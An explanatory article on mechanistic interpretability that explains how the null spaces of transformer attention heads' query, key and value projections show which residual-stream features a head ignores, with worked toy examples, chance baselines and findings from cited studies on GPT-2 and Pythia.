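# What attention heads ignore: reading the null spaces of query, key and value projections

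## What is the null space of an attention head's projection?

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that carry information from one word of a text to another. A head receives the model's internal state through three matrices, its query, key and value projections. Each matrix turns a long list of numbers into a much shorter one, so some information is lost. The null space of a projection is the set of input directions that the matrix maps exactly to zero. Whatever the model stores along those directions has no effect on the matrix's output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, use null spaces to describe which properties of a text a head ignores.

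"Read", "write" and "ignore" are common shorthand in this literature for facts about matrices. A projection reads a direction if moving the input along that direction changes the projection's output.

### The residual stream and its features

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream. The width d is the same at every layer and ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. Anything one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, so a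 head late in the model receives many contributions from earlier layers, whether or not they are relevant to that head's function.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a noun being plural. Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, or to a small subspace. If the unit vector f is the direction for "plural", the dot product of f with the vector x at some token measures how strongly x carries the feature, and adding a positive multiple of f to x strengthens the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a wide range of experiments that support this assumption. They add that the directions need not line up with the individual coordinates of the vector. Elhage and colleagues give the reason in principle, which is that rotating the whole stream, together with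 every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

The directions also don't have to be at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

### One attention head, step by step

Write x_t for the residual stream at position t. The head's query, key and value projections, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each have d columns and only d_head rows, where d_head is the head dimension, often 64 or 128. The head first computes three short vectors:

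query q_t = W_Q x_t, key k_s = W_K x_s, value v_s = W_V x_s

The query comes from the token that the head is currently updating, the keys and values from that token and the ones before it. The dot product of q_t and k_s is the score of position s. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d_head) / Σ over s′ of exp(q_t · k_s′ / √d_head)

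Finally, the head averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix W_O, maps the average back up to d dimensions. The head adds the result to the residual stream at position t. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, while values determine what it takes from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress how separate these two roles are. If one fixes the attention weights at their recorded values, the head's output becomes a linear function of its input.

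A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives attention not needed elsewhere. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that 60 percent of all attention went to such tokens. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), this does little harm because a sink's value vector shrinks to almost nothing in training, so a head that attends there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

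Real models add other steps around the projection, but these mostly leave the null space unchanged. Before each projection, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread and applies learned weights. Elhage and colleagues show that the subtraction and the weights can be merged into the projection matrix. The division scales the whole vector by a single number, which cannot move it into or out of the null space. That number depends on the entire vector, though, so directions in the null space can still have a small effect on the output. Some models also add a constant bias after the projection, which cancels when comparing two inputs. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, but they do this after the projection, so the rotation cannot restore what the projection removed.

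### Null space, read subspace, rank and singular values

Let W be any one of the three projections. Multiplying x by W means taking the dot product of x with each row of W, which gives d_head numbers. A vector z lies in the null space when all these dot products are zero:

W z = 0

A vector z in the null space of W is at right angles to every row of W. The rows span the read subspace, the directions that can affect the output. Any residual vector x splits in exactly one way into a part r in the read subspace and a part n in the null space. Since W n = 0, the output W x equals W r, whatever n is.

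The rank of W is the dimension of its read subspace, which equals the number of linearly independent rows. A matrix with d_head rows has rank at most d_head. The dimensions of the read subspace and the null space add up to the width d, so the null space has d minus rank dimensions.

Two inputs x and y give the same output exactly when their difference lies in the null space, because W x − W y = W(x − y). The whole method relies on this fact. An actual residual vector practically never lies in a null space, and it does not need to, because the method concerns the difference between two vectors. If the vectors differ only in some feature, such as whether the same verb is in the past or present tense, the question is whether the matrix maps that difference to zero.

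The projection responds more strongly to some directions in the read subspace than to others. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, and it scales the length of an input along each one by a fixed factor, called a singular value. A unit step along a direction with singular value 5, for example, changes the output by a vector of length 5. Null directions have singular value zero. Training rarely produces a singular value of exactly zero, so the exact null space comes mainly from the matrix having fewer rows than columns. Directions with tiny but nonzero singular values form an approximate null space, whose size depends on the threshold researchers choose.

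### A small example

Take a residual stream of four dimensions and a head dimension of two. Let the projection W have the rows

(3, 0, 4, 0)
(0, 2, 0, 0)

The null space is the set of vectors z = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) with 3z₁ + 4z₃ = 0 and 2z₂ = 0. The first equation gives z₃ = −¾z₁, the second gives z₂ = 0, and z₄ can take any value. The solutions are all combinations of (4, 0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so the null space has two dimensions, which is the width of four minus the rank of two. The rows are at right angles, so their lengths, 5 and 2, are the singular values.

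Suppose this toy model represents "plural" along p = (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and "past tense" along f = (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). These are orthogonal unit vectors. Then W p = (1.8 + 3.2, 0) = (5, 0), while W f = (2.4 − 2.4, 0) = (0, 0). The projection applies its largest gain to the plural direction and maps the past-tense direction to zero.

The same thing shows up in full residual vectors:

| Input | Vector x | Output W x |
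|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Five units of "past tense" added | (5, 1, −2, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Five units of "plural" added | (4, 1, 5, 1) | (32, 2) |

The first two vectors differ in two of their four coordinates, by 4 and by 3, but W maps them to the same output. This is hard to see from the individual entries of W. The fourth column is all zeros, so the fourth coordinate clearly has no effect on the output. But tense occupies the first and third coordinates, where W has its largest entries, and it vanishes because the two contributions cancel.

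### How much a real head must discard

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a head dimension of 64. Each projection has 64 rows, so its rank is at most 64 and its null space has at least 704 dimensions, or about 92 percent of the residual stream. The null space would be larger if some rows were linearly dependent. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, assume that the rows are independent, and found this reasonably well supported when they estimated ranks from the singular values.

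In larger models, each projection discards a larger share of the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write that the head dimension is typically between about 1/10 and 1/100 of the model's width, so a projection discards about 90 to 99 percent of the dimensions. One of their test models had 32 heads of dimension 128, which gives a width of 4,096. Each projection in that model maps at least 3,968 dimensions to zero.

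The size of the null space does not depend on what the head has learned, so a head with random weights has one just as large. In GPT-2 small, on average eleven twelfths of a random direction's squared length lies in the null space of any given projection. A feature that lies mostly in a null space therefore needs no explanation unless more of it lies there than chance would predict.

Comparisons between heads also need a chance baseline, because even unrelated subspaces overlap a little. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the overlap of two heads' subspaces on a scale that, for GPT-2 small, runs from 0 (at right angles) to 64 (identical). By their formula, two random subspaces have an average overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

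A whole layer may still lose nothing, because one head can pick up what another drops. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and 12 times 64 is 768, so the stacked value projections of one layer form a square matrix that may have no null space. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.28 billion parameters whose stacked value matrix had to preserve all lengths and angles, so it had no null space. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14.24, against 14.21 for the ordinary version. Avoiding a null space across the layer is harder in many recent models, where several heads share one key and one value projection to save time, because the stacked matrices then have fewer rows.

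### Where the idea comes from

The field's picture of attention heads comes from the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, in which each head reads from small subspaces of the stream, fixed by W_Q, W_K and W_V, and writes to another, fixed by W_O. They studied how heads communicate in toy attention-only transformers with at most two layers. If an early head writes only into the null space of a later head's key projection, the product of that projection and the early head's output matrix is zero, and the later head's keys contain no direct contribution from the early head. They measured communication between heads by dividing the size of the product by the sizes of its factors.

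In a two-layer model, the measure initially showed one strong link, and the others looked negligible. Certain second-layer heads built their keys from the output of a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. These second-layer heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. A published correction later traced part of the result to a software bug. The main link remained, but two of the second-layer heads also drew on another first-layer head. This is a small reason for caution when inferring from weights that one component does not read another.

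The attention score between two tokens is x_tᵀ B x_s, where x_t and x_s are their residual vectors and B = W_Qᵀ W_K. B has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that its rank is at most the head dimension. The same bound holds for W_O W_V, the matrix that carries content from one token to another.

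### Three claims behind the word "ignore"

The claim that a head ignores a feature can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the narrowest sense, a head ignores a feature when the weights of one of its projections cannot respond to it. The feature's direction f lies in the null space of the projection matrix W, so W(x + c f) = W x for every input x and every amount c. This can be established from the matrix alone, without any text. It holds for one projection at a time, so a head whose value projection has f in its null space may still attend to tokens because of f, through its keys.

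A different claim is that the head does not respond to a direction on real text, even though its weights may be able to read it. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if it lies in the null space of everything downstream, and dormant if it could change the output but hardly varies between the inputs under study. An analysis of weights can also take data into account. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) weight each axis by how much the data vary along it before comparing the read subspaces of heads.

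In another case from their study, the direction varies and the projection reads it, but the head still does nothing with it. They split the matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces. One piece is mainly in a single head's query projection and responds strongly to "is", "seems" and other linking verbs. This response affects the model's output when the verb follows "there" or "it", but usually not when it follows "she" or "they", because then no earlier token has a matching key, which examining null spaces would not reveal.

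Testing a claim about a model's behaviour requires an intervention. The standard tool is activation patching, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes as copying part of a model's state from one input into another and watching the output. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the state of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's state with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

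The strongest claim is that training made the head ignore the feature for a reason. Neither the weights nor the behaviour of a finished model can establish this alone, because every head has to discard most directions anyway. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raise the question for massive activations, which are coordinates of the residual stream with far larger values than the rest. Several kinds of projection barely read these coordinates. To test whether training maintains this or it is incidental, they perturbed the weights that multiply these coordinates and measured how sharply the model's error rose. They also retrained models in which a chosen projection was prevented from ignoring the coordinates.

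## How are ignored directions found from the weights?

To check whether a projection can respond to a feature, a researcher needs the projection's weights and a direction for the feature, such as the difference between the average residual vectors of plural and singular nouns. The researcher merges the normalisation layer into the projection, finds the directions that affect the merged matrix's output, builds a projector onto the space orthogonal to them, and measures how much of the feature's direction lies in that space. These steps take a fraction of a second for a single head and require no text. The result is a percentage, and judging whether it is unusual is harder than calculating it.

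### Folding in the normalisation layer

For models with LayerNorm, the standard form of layer normalisation, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a projection receives as

LN(x) = (1/σ(x)) · D C x + β

The matrix C subtracts the mean, the diagonal matrix D holds the learned gains, σ(x) is the standard deviation of the coordinates, and β is a learned constant. Merging C and D into the projection gives

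W′ = W D C

The constant β and the division by σ(x) stay outside the matrix. Because C maps any vector with equal entries to zero, that direction lies in the null space of every projection in the model. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so their W′ is W D.

The gains can change the null space because they scale coordinates by different amounts. Take the toy projection with rows (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), which maps the past-tense direction f = (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) to zero. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm with gains 1, 1, ½ and 1. Merging the gains into the projection gives the rows (3, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0). The first output for f is then 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, because the two contributions no longer cancel. A researcher who left out the gains would wrongly report that the head ignores f.

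Merging the normalisation layer into the weights is easy to skip by accident. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that TransformerLens, a software library widely used in this field, used to do this by default when loading a model, but version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original weights. Two researchers who load the same model with different versions may therefore be analysing different matrices.

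### From the merged matrix to a share

The singular value decomposition gives the perpendicular input directions of W′ together with their singular values. A head of dimension m normally has m nonzero singular values, and the corresponding unit vectors v₁, …, v_m span its read subspace. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the projector onto the null space is

N = I − V Vᵀ

Multiplying any vector by N keeps the part that the head cannot read and removes the rest. For a feature with unit direction f, the null occupancy is the squared length of what remains:

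η(f) = ‖N f‖² = 1 − [(v₁ · f)² + … + (v_m · f)²]

The merged toy matrix has singular values of about 3.6 and 2, with input directions (0.83, 0, 0.55, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The dot products of f with these directions are 0.33 and 0, so the null occupancy of past tense is 1 − 0.33² ≈ 0.89. The stored weights would have given a null occupancy of 1.

This calculation treats directions with large and small singular values alike. Murphy (2026) argues for this in *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*. Murphy fine-tuned GPT-2 small with random noise added to every normalised read of the residual stream, and counted two inputs as distinguishable to the extent that their noisy versions did not overlap. The merged projection splits into a projection onto perpendicular directions followed by an invertible transformation. The first step can discard distinctions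 between inputs but cannot create them, and the second loses no information, so only the read subspace affects which inputs the head can tell apart.

The argument depends on Murphy adding the noise before the projection, so that the weights amplify signal and noise equally. But an attention score is a sum of contributions from many directions, and a direction with a tiny singular value adds little to it. The singular values therefore affect how much a feature influences the head, even when they do not affect whether its information survives.

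### What chance alone produces

A random direction has an expected null occupancy of 1 − m/d, or 91.7 percent in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across random directions is

√[2m(d − m) / (d²(d + 2))]

which comes to 1.4 percentage points. A report that "92 percent of this feature lies in the head's null space" is therefore no finding at all.

The table below converts null occupancies in GPT-2 small into comparisons with chance.

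| Null occupancy | Share read, relative to a random direction | Distance from chance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 times | −8.3 |
| 92% | 0.96 times | +0.2 |
| 95% | 0.6 times | +2.4 |
| 97% | 0.36 times | +3.8 |
| 99% | 0.12 times | +5.2 |

The first row is the most likely to mislead, because four fifths of the feature lies in the null space, but the head's read subspace still contains more than twice as much of it as expected by chance.

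The more heads a researcher searches, the higher the null occupancy must be to suggest that a head ignores a feature. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and thus 432 query, key and value projections. A random direction will typically have a null occupancy of about 95 percent in whichever of these projections ignores it most.

The same comparison applies to the toy example, which has four dimensions and a two-dimensional read subspace. A random direction's null occupancy is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so one random direction in nine would match or exceed the 0.89 of past tense. The gain for past tense is 1.2, a third of the largest gain the matrix applies to any direction. The projection therefore reads past tense weakly, but the weights give no evidence that training made the head ignore it.

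Random directions are only a minimum baseline, since features occupy the parts of the residual stream that the model uses, and trained heads are likely to favour those parts too. Other features of the same kind are a stricter baseline. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study of massive activations compared the massive coordinates with all the model's other coordinates, which controls for the matrices' general effect on coordinates.

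### Approximate null spaces

Under the exact definition, a direction counts as read if its gain is nonzero, whether that gain is 0.001 or 5. Wang notes that a trained head often has far fewer directions that matter than directions with nonzero gain. A tiny change to the weights could also create or remove a null direction in the square matrix formed by stacking all the heads of a layer.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the exact null space brittle for this reason and replace it with an approximate one. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the squared singular values of a projection, including any zeros. The direction v_i belongs to the approximate null space if it meets both of these conditions:

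λ_i ≤ 0.01 λ₁

λ_i + λ_{i+1} + … ≤ 0.01 (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The second condition discards the directions with the smallest gains, up to a combined 1 percent of the total squared gain. On its own, it would wrongly discard directions from a matrix that treats all directions nearly alike. In a matrix with 2,048 equal singular values, for instance, it would label 20 arbitrary directions null even though the matrix responds to them as strongly as to the others. The first condition prevents this. Its threshold applies to squared gains, so a direction qualifies only if its gain is at most a tenth of the largest.

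Suppose a projection has singular values 10, 5, 0.9 and 0.5. Their squares are 100, 25, 0.81 and 0.25, which add up to about 126. The last two squares are both below 1, and their sum, 1.06, is below 1 percent of the total, so both directions belong to the approximate null space. If the third singular value were 1.05 instead, its square would exceed 1 and only the last direction would qualify. Results near the cutoff can depend on the thresholds, so a careful analysis would try several.

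The formula for null occupancy stays the same, except that the projector onto the approximate null space replaces N. The 91.7 percent baseline no longer applies, because the approximate null space is larger by an amount that differs between heads. Each head's baseline is instead the number of dimensions in its approximate null space divided by d.

The occupancies that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues publish seem to be on a different scale from the values their formula gives. A matrix that preserves all lengths has no approximate null space, so the formula gives every coordinate an occupancy of 0, but their results list 0.50 for such a matrix. Comparing the published values with one another is safer than interpreting them as shares.

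### The erasure score

Null occupancy requires a decision about which directions count as null. The erasure score, also from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, avoids that decision by comparing the weight on one coordinate with the average. It starts from the input-side Gram matrix G = WᵀW, which has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entry G_kk is the sum of the squared weights that multiply coordinate k, or equivalently the squared length of the output when coordinate k changes by one unit. The trace tr G is the sum of all the diagonal entries, so tr G / d is their average. The score is

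era_k = 1 / (1 + d G_kk / tr G)

The fraction d G_kk / tr G is the coordinate's squared weight divided by the average squared weight. A coordinate with the average squared weight scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and one with a third of the average scores 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. A coordinate with three times the average scores 0.25, and one with no weight scores 1. A coordinate that scores 0.75 still has 58 percent of the typical gain (the square root of a third), so that score does not mean near-total neglect.

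The score is defined for coordinates because massive activations sit in individual coordinates. Replacing G_kk with fᵀGf extends it to any unit direction f. For past tense in the merged toy matrix, fᵀGf is 1.2² = 1.44, and the average is (13 + 4)/4 = 4.25. The fraction is 0.34 and the score is 0.75, which agrees with the finding that the matrix reads past tense weakly.

The erasure score and null occupancy can disagree because the erasure score accounts for gains, while null occupancy accounts only for angles. For example, a direction might have 90 percent of its squared length in the null space and the remaining 10 percent along an input direction with ten times the average squared gain. Its null occupancy is 0.9, but the fraction in the erasure score is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the score is exactly average. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a similar pattern in key projections, where massive coordinates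 lean toward the approximate null space but have erasure scores only slightly above 0.5. The erasure score is the more informative measure of whether the head's output changes when the feature changes.

### One head or a whole layer

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add up the Gram matrices of all the heads in a layer before computing their scores. A layer's score can hide large differences between heads, so a claim about a particular head requires that head's own matrix. Suppose a layer has twelve heads with equally large weights overall. If eleven of them give a coordinate no weight and the twelfth gives it twelve times the average, the layer's erasure score is 0.5, the same as if all twelve gave it average weight. A layer score of 0.75 could come from twelve heads that each give the coordinate a third of the average weight, or from four heads that give it average weight and eight that give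 it none.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) measures individual heads to find those that read a feature, rather than those that ignore it. It starts with a subspace that causal experiments had linked to the model's answer. It normalises the columns of a layer's query matrix, multiplies the matrix by a basis of the subspace, splits the product into one block per head and takes the size of each block. Heads with large blocks read the subspace strongly. This ranking compares heads with one another instead of with chance, so it can find the main readers but can't show that the lowest-ranked heads ignore the subspace.

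### Comparing what two heads read

Yamagiwa and colleagues call their measure of the overlap between two heads' subspaces the projection kernel. It uses principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on, until there are m angles. The kernel adds up their squared cosines:

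PK = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_m = tr(P P′)

where P and P′ are the projectors onto the two subspaces. If the subspaces are built from the same set of perpendicular directions, the kernel simply counts the directions they have in common.

When both are read subspaces, dividing by m gives the average share of one head's read directions that the other head also reads. The remainder lies in the other head's null space. For two random subspaces, whose average kernel is m²/d, the variance is

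2m²(d − m)² / [d²(d − 1)(d + 2)]

In GPT-2 small, the random average of 5.3 is a share of 8.3 percent, the same as for a single random direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared query with query, key with key, value with value and output with output subspaces, and found an average of 7.65, or 12 percent, over all pairs of heads. Heads overlap more than expected by chance, but a typical head still ignores most of what another head reads.

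They warn against treating the random model as a significance test. The actual scores are spread differently from the random ones even for value and output subspaces, the pairing whose average is closest to chance. Random scores vary so little that very small departures from them can look decisive.

The kernel does not use singular values, whereas Elhage and colleagues' older measure of communication between heads, the composition score, does. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 percent of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Including singular values therefore matters most for the strongest links, which are the ones researchers are likely to report.

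Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the kernel with the composition score on a task with a well-studied circuit, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They checked how well high scores picked out the 36 heads with known roles. The kernel scored 0.395 on average, where 1 is perfect, and the composition score 0.265. For links into value projections, however, other similarity measures did better than both. The composition score also depended on how the weights were prepared. On the original weights, its strongest links involved 46 heads, 14 with known roles. On preprocessed weights, with the normalisation layer merged in, they involved 34 heads, only 6 with known roles.

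### The communication map

Wang's communication map extends the composition score from selected heads to every possible link in a model, including links to and from individual neurons. For a component that writes to the residual stream through a matrix B and a later component that reads through a matrix R, the squared coupling coefficient is

C² = ‖R B‖² / (‖R‖² ‖B‖²)

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of all squared entries. This equals a weighted average of squared cosines between the reader's input directions and the writer's output directions, with the largest weights on the directions that have the largest gains. If one side is rotated at random, the expected value of C² is exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values. Wang also derives the exact variance, so each pair of heads gets a z-score, its distance from chance in standard deviations. The full map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes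 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on one consumer graphics card.

For the link from a head's output to a later head's keys, Wang uses the combined query-key matrix to identify which directions the later head reads. Using the key projection alone would include directions that no query ever matches, which cannot affect attention.

Across seven models, between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance. For links into keys in GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs are coupled more strongly than chance and 34 percent, which Wang calls avoidant, more weakly. Before training, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs fall beyond two standard deviations on either side, so training affects what falls in a head's null space. In two Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots of training, strong coupling appears within the first thousand steps and avoidance between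 steps 1,000 and 4,000.

Avoidance is usually far from complete, however. These heads consistently read less of one another's output than chance would predict, but they do not ignore it. The typical avoidant pair for keys in GPT-2 small has a z-score of −8. For one pair that Wang examined closely, the z-score would have been −36 if the reader had read none of the writer's output. On that pair's scale, −8 means that C² is still more than three quarters of its chance value.

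Wang also tested whether the map reflects what heads do. Grouping GPT-2 small's heads by their strongest links produced five communities. One, with 30 heads, contained all five known induction heads, the kind of copying head that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer model. Wang then fed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7 percent of this advantage. Freezing random sets of heads, matched for size and layer, removed a median of 1.9 percent, and freezing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 percent. Grouping heads by their weights thus found some that contribute to copying but that tests of individual heads had missed. Wang chose this community because it contained the known induction heads, so the result does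 not show that the other four communities have functions of their own.

### Scoring one direction against every head

The map can also start from a direction instead of a pair of heads. Wang treats a unit direction v as if it were a writer and scores it against a matrix with Gram matrix G:

C² = vᵀGv / tr G

For a single coordinate, the erasure score equals 1/(1 + d C²), so a score of 0.5 means the coupling is at its chance level, C² = 1/d.

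Adding up a direction's scores over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, plus the matrices that handle the model's input and output tokens, shows how much the whole model uses that direction. Wang calls the method reader-writer PCA, after principal component analysis, because it finds the perpendicular directions with the highest totals. From the top ten, Wang selected the two most closely tied to a token's position and least to its identity, reasoning that copying depends on position. The Pythia models have no matrix of position vectors, so for them Wang used recorded activations as well as weights to make this selection.

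Wang then removed the two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the final output. For comparison, Wang also removed the two directions along which the model's activations vary most, and two random directions. The table shows how much of the copying advantage each removal destroyed, with the increase in loss on ordinary text in parentheses.

| Model | Reader-writer directions | Main activation directions | Random directions |
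|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) | 0.2% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 88.5% (+7.7) | 1.3% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) | 0.1% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% (+8.1) | 42.0% (+3.8) | 3.0% (+0.2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 78.0% (+7.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

In the GPT-2 models, removing the reader-writer directions hurt copying about as much as removing the main activation directions, but damaged ordinary prediction much less. This is good evidence that the weights can be used to find directions with a fairly specific function. The Pythia results are harder to interpret because the loss rose by 8 or 9. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so after such an increase a model can barely predict text, and we would expect it to stop copying too.

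These experiments used the directions that the heads share most. The directions with the lowest totals are the natural candidates for what a model's heads collectively ignore, and a test would be to remove them and check whether anything changes. Wang's deletions support the claim that strongly coupled directions matter, but they don't yet show that weakly coupled ones can be ignored.

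## How do the query, key and value null spaces differ?

A feature in the null space of the query projection cannot affect where the head attends from the token it is updating. A feature in the null space of the key projection cannot make a token attract or lose attention. If a feature lies in the null space of the value projection, the head cannot copy it from a token, however much attention that token receives. Heads that share a key projection also share its null space, but their query null spaces can differ.

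### Read by the key, discarded by the value

In one example prompt, an apple is in box O, a banana is in box Z, and the question is which box holds the banana. Suppose earlier layers have stored, at each box's letter, which object the box holds. A head can then answer by attending to the letter where "banana" is stored and copying that letter.

A toy version needs three dimensions. The first holds the object in the box (1 for apple, −1 for banana), the second the letter (1 for O, −1 for Z), and the third the object in the question (1 for apple, −1 for banana). With a head dimension of one, each projection is a single row:

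W_Q = (0, 0, 2), W_K = (2, 0, 0), W_V = (0, 1, 0)

The question about the banana produces a query of −2. The table shows what happens when the boxes swap letters or objects, with outputs rounded.

| Input | Keys | Attended box | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in O, banana in Z | 2, −2 | second | 1, −1 | −1 (Z) |
| Letters swapped | 2, −2 | second | −1, 1 | 1 (O) |
| Objects swapped | −2, 2 | first | 1, −1 | 1 (O) |

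Swapping the objects leaves both values unchanged, because the object lies in the null space of the value projection. The output still flips, because the attention moves to the other box. The value null space therefore limits what a head can copy, but the head's output can still depend on features in that space. Changing a feature at an attended token is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged only if the feature lies in the null spaces of both the key and value projections.

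The output matrix W_O normally has full rank, so it maps no nonzero value vector to zero. W_O W_V then has the same null space as W_V.

### The combined query-key matrix

Without biases and the scaling by √d_head, the score is x_tᵀ B x_s, with B = W_Qᵀ W_K. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Adding c units of a feature f to the current token changes the score of token s by c fᵀB x_s, so the same feature can raise one token's score and lower another's.

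A direction u at the current token affects no score when uᵀB = 0, or equivalently

W_Kᵀ (W_Q u) = 0

This means that the vector W_Q u is orthogonal to every column of W_K. If W_K has full rank, its columns span all d_head dimensions, so W_Q u must be zero and the query-side null space of B equals the null space of W_Q. The same argument applies to the key side if W_Q has full rank. If W_K has lower rank, the query-side null space of B also contains directions that W_Q maps to nonzero vectors orthogonal to every key.

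Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that for any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q with S W_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀ W_K leaves every score unchanged. This replacement preserves the exact null space of W_Q but can change its singular values, or gains. Suppose a query projection has the rows (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), with gains of 5 and 2. Dividing the first row by 50 and multiplying the first row of the key projection by 50 leaves the head's attention unchanged, but the query gains become 0.1 and 2. The direction that had the largest gain is now in the approximate null space.

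Approximate null spaces and erasure scores computed from W_Q or W_K alone therefore depend partly on how gain is arbitrarily divided between the two matrices. Computing them from B avoids this. Gain can also be divided arbitrarily between the value and output matrices, so W_O W_V is safer to use there.

Training doesn't fix the division between query and key either. Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare and tracked the difference W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ, which ideal gradient descent would hold constant. It stayed nearly constant under plain gradient descent but drifted under AdamW, a standard training algorithm.

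### When real keys fill fewer dimensions

A key projection of full rank may still produce keys that span only part of the head's space. A query direction then has no effect on attention scores for a given text if W_Q maps it to a vector orthogonal to every key in that text. For example, if the keys in a GPT-2 small head spanned only 20 of its 64 dimensions, 748 of the 768 query-side dimensions would have no effect, compared with the 704 calculated from the weights alone.

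Measurements suggest that something like this is common, though real keys usually have small components in many directions rather than exact zeros. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports singular values that fall off rapidly for the keys of Qwen2.5-7B and a version of LLaMA-3-8B. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) compared the keys of nine models with two randomised baselines and found real keys more concentrated in all nine. In the smallest model, Pythia-160M, shuffling the tokens reproduced 0.819 of the concentration score of 0.885, so the concentration mostly reflects the overall distribution of keys rather than the order of the text. This distinction matters little for the null space, because the query directions go unused either way.

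Evidence about values is more mixed. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) found slightly higher effective ranks for values than for queries and keys in large models, and the literature summary in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) concludes that how well values compress depends on the model and the method. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) found that in the final layer of a pretrained model, most heads needed fewer than half of their value dimensions to cover 90 percent of the squared length. The remaining dimensions were still usable, because when *ReasonCACHE* trained extra vectors for the heads to attend to, about 80 percent of those vectors' squared length lay outside the main value subspace.

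### What softmax discards

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, a fact that *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor:

exp(a_s + c) / Σ exp(a_s′ + c) = exp(a_s) / Σ exp(a_s′)

Scores of 1 and 3 give weights of 12 and 88 percent, and so do scores of 101 and 103.

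A head's attention can therefore be unaffected by a feature that its key projection reads strongly. Suppose every token in a French text carries the feature "French" to the same degree. The feature adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. If one of the tokens were English, its score would shift relative to the others, and the feature would affect attention. The feature could also affect attention through the query, since the current token is French too and a different query can rank the keys differently.

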